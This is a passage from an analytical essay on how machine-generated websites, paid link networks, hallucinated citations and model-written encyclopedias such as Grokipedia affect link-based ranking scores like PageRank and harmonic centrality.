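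The true share is probably higher, because Binoculars misses text from recent models. The website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, and the detection system then missed all 67 sites that the team made with the new version. It also missed every test site written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, though the team made only seven sites with each model. Pangram, a commercial detector, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a further test, half of them from the new Wix sites. But labelling 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A developer who uses only cheap detectors will mostly find text from older models.

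### Sites that serve a paid link network

One group in the survey consists of 32 sites that look identical and run the same code. Each publishes general articles on one topic, such as jewellery or science. None has adverts or affiliate links, but all link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network in which site owners pay for links to improve their search rankings. The articles presumably exist to make the 32 sites look like ordinary blogs.

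Machine-made links to sites that paid for them break the assumption that people link to pages they think are good. The link graph does not record these payments. Text filters may not help much either, since a fluent article about jewellery can pass a quality classifier whatever it links to.

PageRank does limit how much such a group can sell. Suppose each of the 32 sites has a score of 1 and links to the same 100 customers. Each customer gains

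$$32 \times \frac{0.85}{100} \approx 0.27$$

and would gain a tenth of that if there were 1,000 customers. Harmonic centrality has no such limit. Each customer gains 32 if the sites had no path to it before, however many other customers they link to. That is tiny beside the scores of prominent hosts, but it could matter for the order of obscure ones.

### Many sites with one owner

Scores on a domain graph also treat sites with different names as separate sources, even when they have the same owner. *DeGenTWeb* looked for shared owners by comparing the account numbers that sites use to collect advertising revenue. Google's AdSense programme pays all revenue for one number to the same account. Among sites with such a number, 17.3% of the machine-dominated ones shared it with another site in the survey, compared with 8.8% of the rest.

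The largest group has 18 machine-dominated sites about recipes, homes and lifestyle, with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with a machine-made portrait. The team did not report whether the 18 sites link to one another, so they are evidence of common ownership but not of a link farm. If they all recommended the same shop, though, a domain graph would count one source as 18.

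A developer could merge sites that share an account number before computing scores. The merged site should get one baseline weight instead of 18. Under Node Redirect, if it kept all 18, it would also keep all the influence the owner gained by splitting.

This check would miss the 32 sites linked to SAPE because they carry no adverts. Their common code revealed them, but identical software is usually weak evidence of a shared owner. The team found 270 groups of machine-dominated sites that used the same combination of software, and only 36 also shared an account number, an email address or a custom footer.

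### Old names with new content

Many machine-dominated sites have old names. The team also collected sites from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions, and labelled 2,470 of them as machine-dominated. The Internet Archive had saved pages from 1,669 of these before 2023. Some of the names had been dormant:

| Earlier history of the name | Machine-dominated sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five pages archived before ChatGPT, apparently unused | 19.5% | 1.6% |
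| At least five pages archived, but none in 2020–2022 | 13.7% | 4.2% |

For example, CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later carried generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos.

Most of the other old sites seem to have switched from human writing to machine-generated text while still active. The team examined 883 that had enough archived pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones. Sites that switched also seem to have published faster after switching. Among those with a steady record, the Internet Archive captured 2.3 times as many new addresses after the launch as before, compared with 0.7 times as many for other sites. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and topics throughout, so a reader would have had little reason to notice the change.

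As in the earlier example of the fungi site, links to an old domain name outlast the author who earned them. If a university library's page linked to the Center for Governmental Studies in 1999 and nobody has edited the page since, the link still raises CGS.org's score. Common Crawl builds its graphs from recent crawls, but the link remains in them because the crawler finds it again on the unedited page.

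A seed set has the same weakness. The library's page may deserve trust, and the link was a good recommendation when a librarian made it. A developer could look for a long gap in a domain name's archive history and ignore links from pages last edited before the gap. That would catch names that had gone dormant but not sites that switched without a break. The team did not count the links these sites had inherited, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

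Bing ranked machine-dominated sites almost as highly as other sites. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for the others, and at least one machine-dominated site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions. This comparison covers only sites that reached the top 20, so Bing may have excluded others. Bing's ranking also uses many signals besides links. Still, a large search engine with far more data than a link graph was not filtering these sites out in 2025.

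### Links that nobody requested

Machine-made links also point to sites whose owners had nothing to do with them. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, followed a new section of a large US telecommunications company's website. The section explains telephone area codes, and the company published all of its 434 pages on July 26, 2026. The analytics company Ahrefs recorded the number of other domains linking to it:

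| Date | Linking domains |
|---|---|
| August 10 | 1 |
| August 25 | 19 |
| September 1 | 19 |
| September 9 | 415 |
| September 24 | 828 |
| October 11 | 913 |

Pagadala attributes the jump to automated networks. About 98% of the new domains ended in .info, .asia or .xyz, and the most common link texts advertised link sellers. He says he did not buy or request any of the links.

These links seem to carry no information about area codes or the company. If the link text is an advertisement, almost any target would work. The section already held 15,830 positions in Google's search results on September 1, so the links did not cause its early success. The network may have picked the section because it was already visible, but the data can't establish that.

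The case also supports the earlier requirement that a new link should never lower its target's score. A spam detector that relies partly on neighbouring hosts, like the one by Castillo and colleagues, could mistake the area-code section for spam.

This case covers only one section of one site, and the two commercial tools used to measure it disagree. Semrush found only 80 linking domains, fewer than its competitor Ahrefs. Both found mostly obscure domains under top-level domains that are cheap to register, so the kind of links is more certain than their number. The links are machine-made because software placed them, but a language model may not have been involved.

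### Which sources models choose

Links that language models choose are harder to find on the web, but researchers have tested how models cite. The clearest evidence concerns academic papers, because citation counts measure their popularity easily. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which models wrote reference lists and strongly favoured papers that were highly cited, recent and published in prestigious venues. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found a weaker preference for highly cited papers. Its models chose them over less cited ones, but the papers they recommended had fewer citations on average than the field's key literature.

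A model could favour highly cited papers because their titles appeared more often in its training data, or because it selects for the qualities that earned the citations. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the signs of status from 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented new author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Each run gave a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and let it cite at most ten.

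All eleven models kept choosing the same papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Eight human experts did the same task on some of the panels, and their combined choices looked random. But one expert made most of these choices, so the experiment could have missed a weak shared preference.

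In these results, each paper had about a one-in-three chance of being cited when a model saw it. The unevenness of the citation counts implies a correlation of about 0.17 to 0.40, depending on the model, between the decisions of two runs of the same model on whether to cite a paper they both saw. If all of that agreement were shared error, even a million such citations would be no stronger evidence than three to six independent ones. Some of the agreement probably reflects real merit, which would make the citations stronger evidence. Using several models wouldn't solve the problem, since the best mixture that Alemohammad and colleagues found still had 55% of the excess concentration.

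The titles and abstracts were real, so the models may also have recognised some of the papers. And choosing among 30 abstracts differs from choosing a link for a web page. Still, the experiment shows that hiding popularity from a model doesn't make its choices independent.

### Invented addresses

A model can link to a page that never existed, whereas a person who adds a link has usually visited the target. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Between 5% and 18% did not work, depending on the system. For 3% to 13% of all the cited addresses, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine also had no copy from any date, so the system had probably invented them, though a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

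A Google research agent had the highest rate of invented web addresses, 13.3%, and gave an average of 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its broken addresses had once worked. The systems in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

A host graph can hide invented addresses. If a model links to a nonexistent page on the website of the US National Institutes of Health, the link is useless to a reader, but the graph still records it and the host's score rises. If models tend to place invented pages on famous hosts, these errors would further raise scores that are already high. A crawler could prevent this by counting a link only after fetching the target page, though Common Crawl fetches too few pages to check every link.

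Checking addresses before publication is easier. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works, and the share of broken addresses in their answers fell below 1%. In a preliminary run, a smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed the test. A working link can still be irrelevant, however, and removing broken links also removes evidence that would help a developer recognise careless ones.

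### Popular and obscure sites in AI search

AI search engines retrieve pages before they write an answer, so their citations depend on a search index as well as the model. Results conflict across studies comparing these engines with ordinary search on whether the engines favour popular sites.

For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo ran 24,000 Google searches across 243 countries. The AI Overviews, the written answers above Google's results, linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to obscure sites than the ordinary results did. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI Overviews and Google's Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to retrieve popular sites.

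Two earlier studies also found that most AI search engines cite less popular sites than traditional search does. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the median site cited by Perplexity's Sonar ranked 5,647th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for ordinary Google results. A GPT model with a search tool cited more popular sites than either, with a median rank of 1,124. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) also found ChatGPT to be the exception among the engines it tested.

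The findings on AI Overviews could both be right if the system cites a few giant sites very often and many obscure sites once or twice. Counting links would then emphasise the giants, while counting distinct sites would emphasise the obscure ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports this kind of pattern for generative search, where a small group of sites recurs and many others get few citations each. Pagadala also found that video and community sites such as YouTube and Reddit received a median of 21% of the citations in Google's AI answers, but only 2% on four other systems. That comparison covers answers that name large American companies, so the shares may differ for other topics.

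The sources that models cite can also change quickly. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. An estimate of which sources models tend to cite may therefore be out of date within months.

All of these studies measure popularity by visits, which is different from link authority. A citation in a chat adds nothing to the web graph until somebody publishes it on a page a crawler can reach.

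### Encyclopedias written by models

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, publishes model-written articles with references. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of its articles, almost the whole site at the time. They found 1,050 references to published conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and 232 to Grok's account on the social network X.

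One of these references is in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. A user had asked Grok to find damaging information about him, and Grok answered with a list of claims that it described as partly speculative. One of those claims later appeared in the encyclopedia, with the conversation cited as its source. The link looks like outside support, but it leads to output from the same family of models.

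Such loops were rare. Triedman and Mantzarlis' figures imply that Grokipedia had roughly 40 million references, so about three in 100,000 pointed to Grok. The missing links to Wikipedia may matter more. More than half of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and the text of those articles was on average about 90% similar to the originals. Yet only 445 references in Grokipedia pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. This breaks the assumption that writers link to the sources they rely on.

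Grokipedia's references were less concentrated than Wikipedia's, with 25.2% going to its 100 most cited domains, compared with 30.4%. They were also of lower quality by the standards of Wikipedia's editors:

| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's references | Share of Grokipedia's references |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
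| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The editors have rated only 880 domains, so most references have no rating. Grokipedia has also changed since. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that earlier studies all used version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2. A Lawfare article quoted by Masnick and Moody in *grokipedia* says the site listed 5.9 million pages by August 2026.

xAI has not disclosed how Grok chose the references. *LLMpedia* (2026) found traces of search tools in published articles, so at least some references probably came from a search engine rather than the model's memory.

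How much a machine-made link raises a site's score depends on the measure. In a domain graph, a single link from Grokipedia adds very little to an obscure site's PageRank, but it could give the site a harmonic centrality score more than half as high as Grokipedia's own.

*LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes a second encyclopedia, a research site with about a million articles generated by several models, which also proposed the links between articles. A host graph omits these links because they stay on one host.

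### The feedback loop

Together, these habits could produce the loop suggested earlier, in which link scores and models' recommendations reinforce each other. The evidence differs from step to step:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A high link score brings more training text | Common Crawl's rules allow central domains more pages |
| More training text leads a model to cite the source more | Not isolated; models favour highly cited papers, but also share preferences when status is hidden |
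| Somebody publishes the model's citation as a link | Seen in Grokipedia; nobody has measured it across the web |
| The new link raises the source's score | Proved for harmonic centrality, and for PageRank if the linking page has a positive score |

No study has followed a source through all four steps. Alemohammad and colleagues came close by running their experiment in rounds and adding papers written by models to the pool after each one. After eleven rounds, the 120 real papers made up 8.3% of the pool and received 15.6% of the citations. But every paper had the same chance of being shown, so earlier citations could not make a paper more visible.

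There is some evidence that Grokipedia selects topics by popularity. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, estimated that a Wikipedia page with very many views had an 83% chance of having a Grokipedia counterpart, compared with 0.5% for an otherwise similar page with few views. Other models now cite Grokipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, about one for every 70 citations of Wikipedia.

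Even if every step works, popular sources need not grow more dominant. Suppose a site receives a share $x$ of all links. Each year, new links replace a fraction $f$ of the old ones, and models choose a fraction $m$ of the new links. People link to the site in proportion to its current share, while models link to it $k$ times as often as that. After a year, its share is

$$x' = x\,\bigl[1 + f\,m\,(k - 1)\bigr]$$

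If $k = 1$, the share stays the same. If $f$ is 15%, $m$ is a third and $k$ is 1.2, a site with 10% of all links has 10.1% a year later and about 11% after ten years. If $k$ is below 1, the site's share falls. The experiments with reference lists suggest that $k$ is above 1 for the best-known sources, while most of the studies of AI search suggest that it is below 1.

The loop can do harm even when $k$ is exactly 1. New links then reproduce the existing distribution, including its mistakes. An overrated site keeps its share of links, and the number of links that seem to support its position keeps growing even though nobody has looked at the site again.
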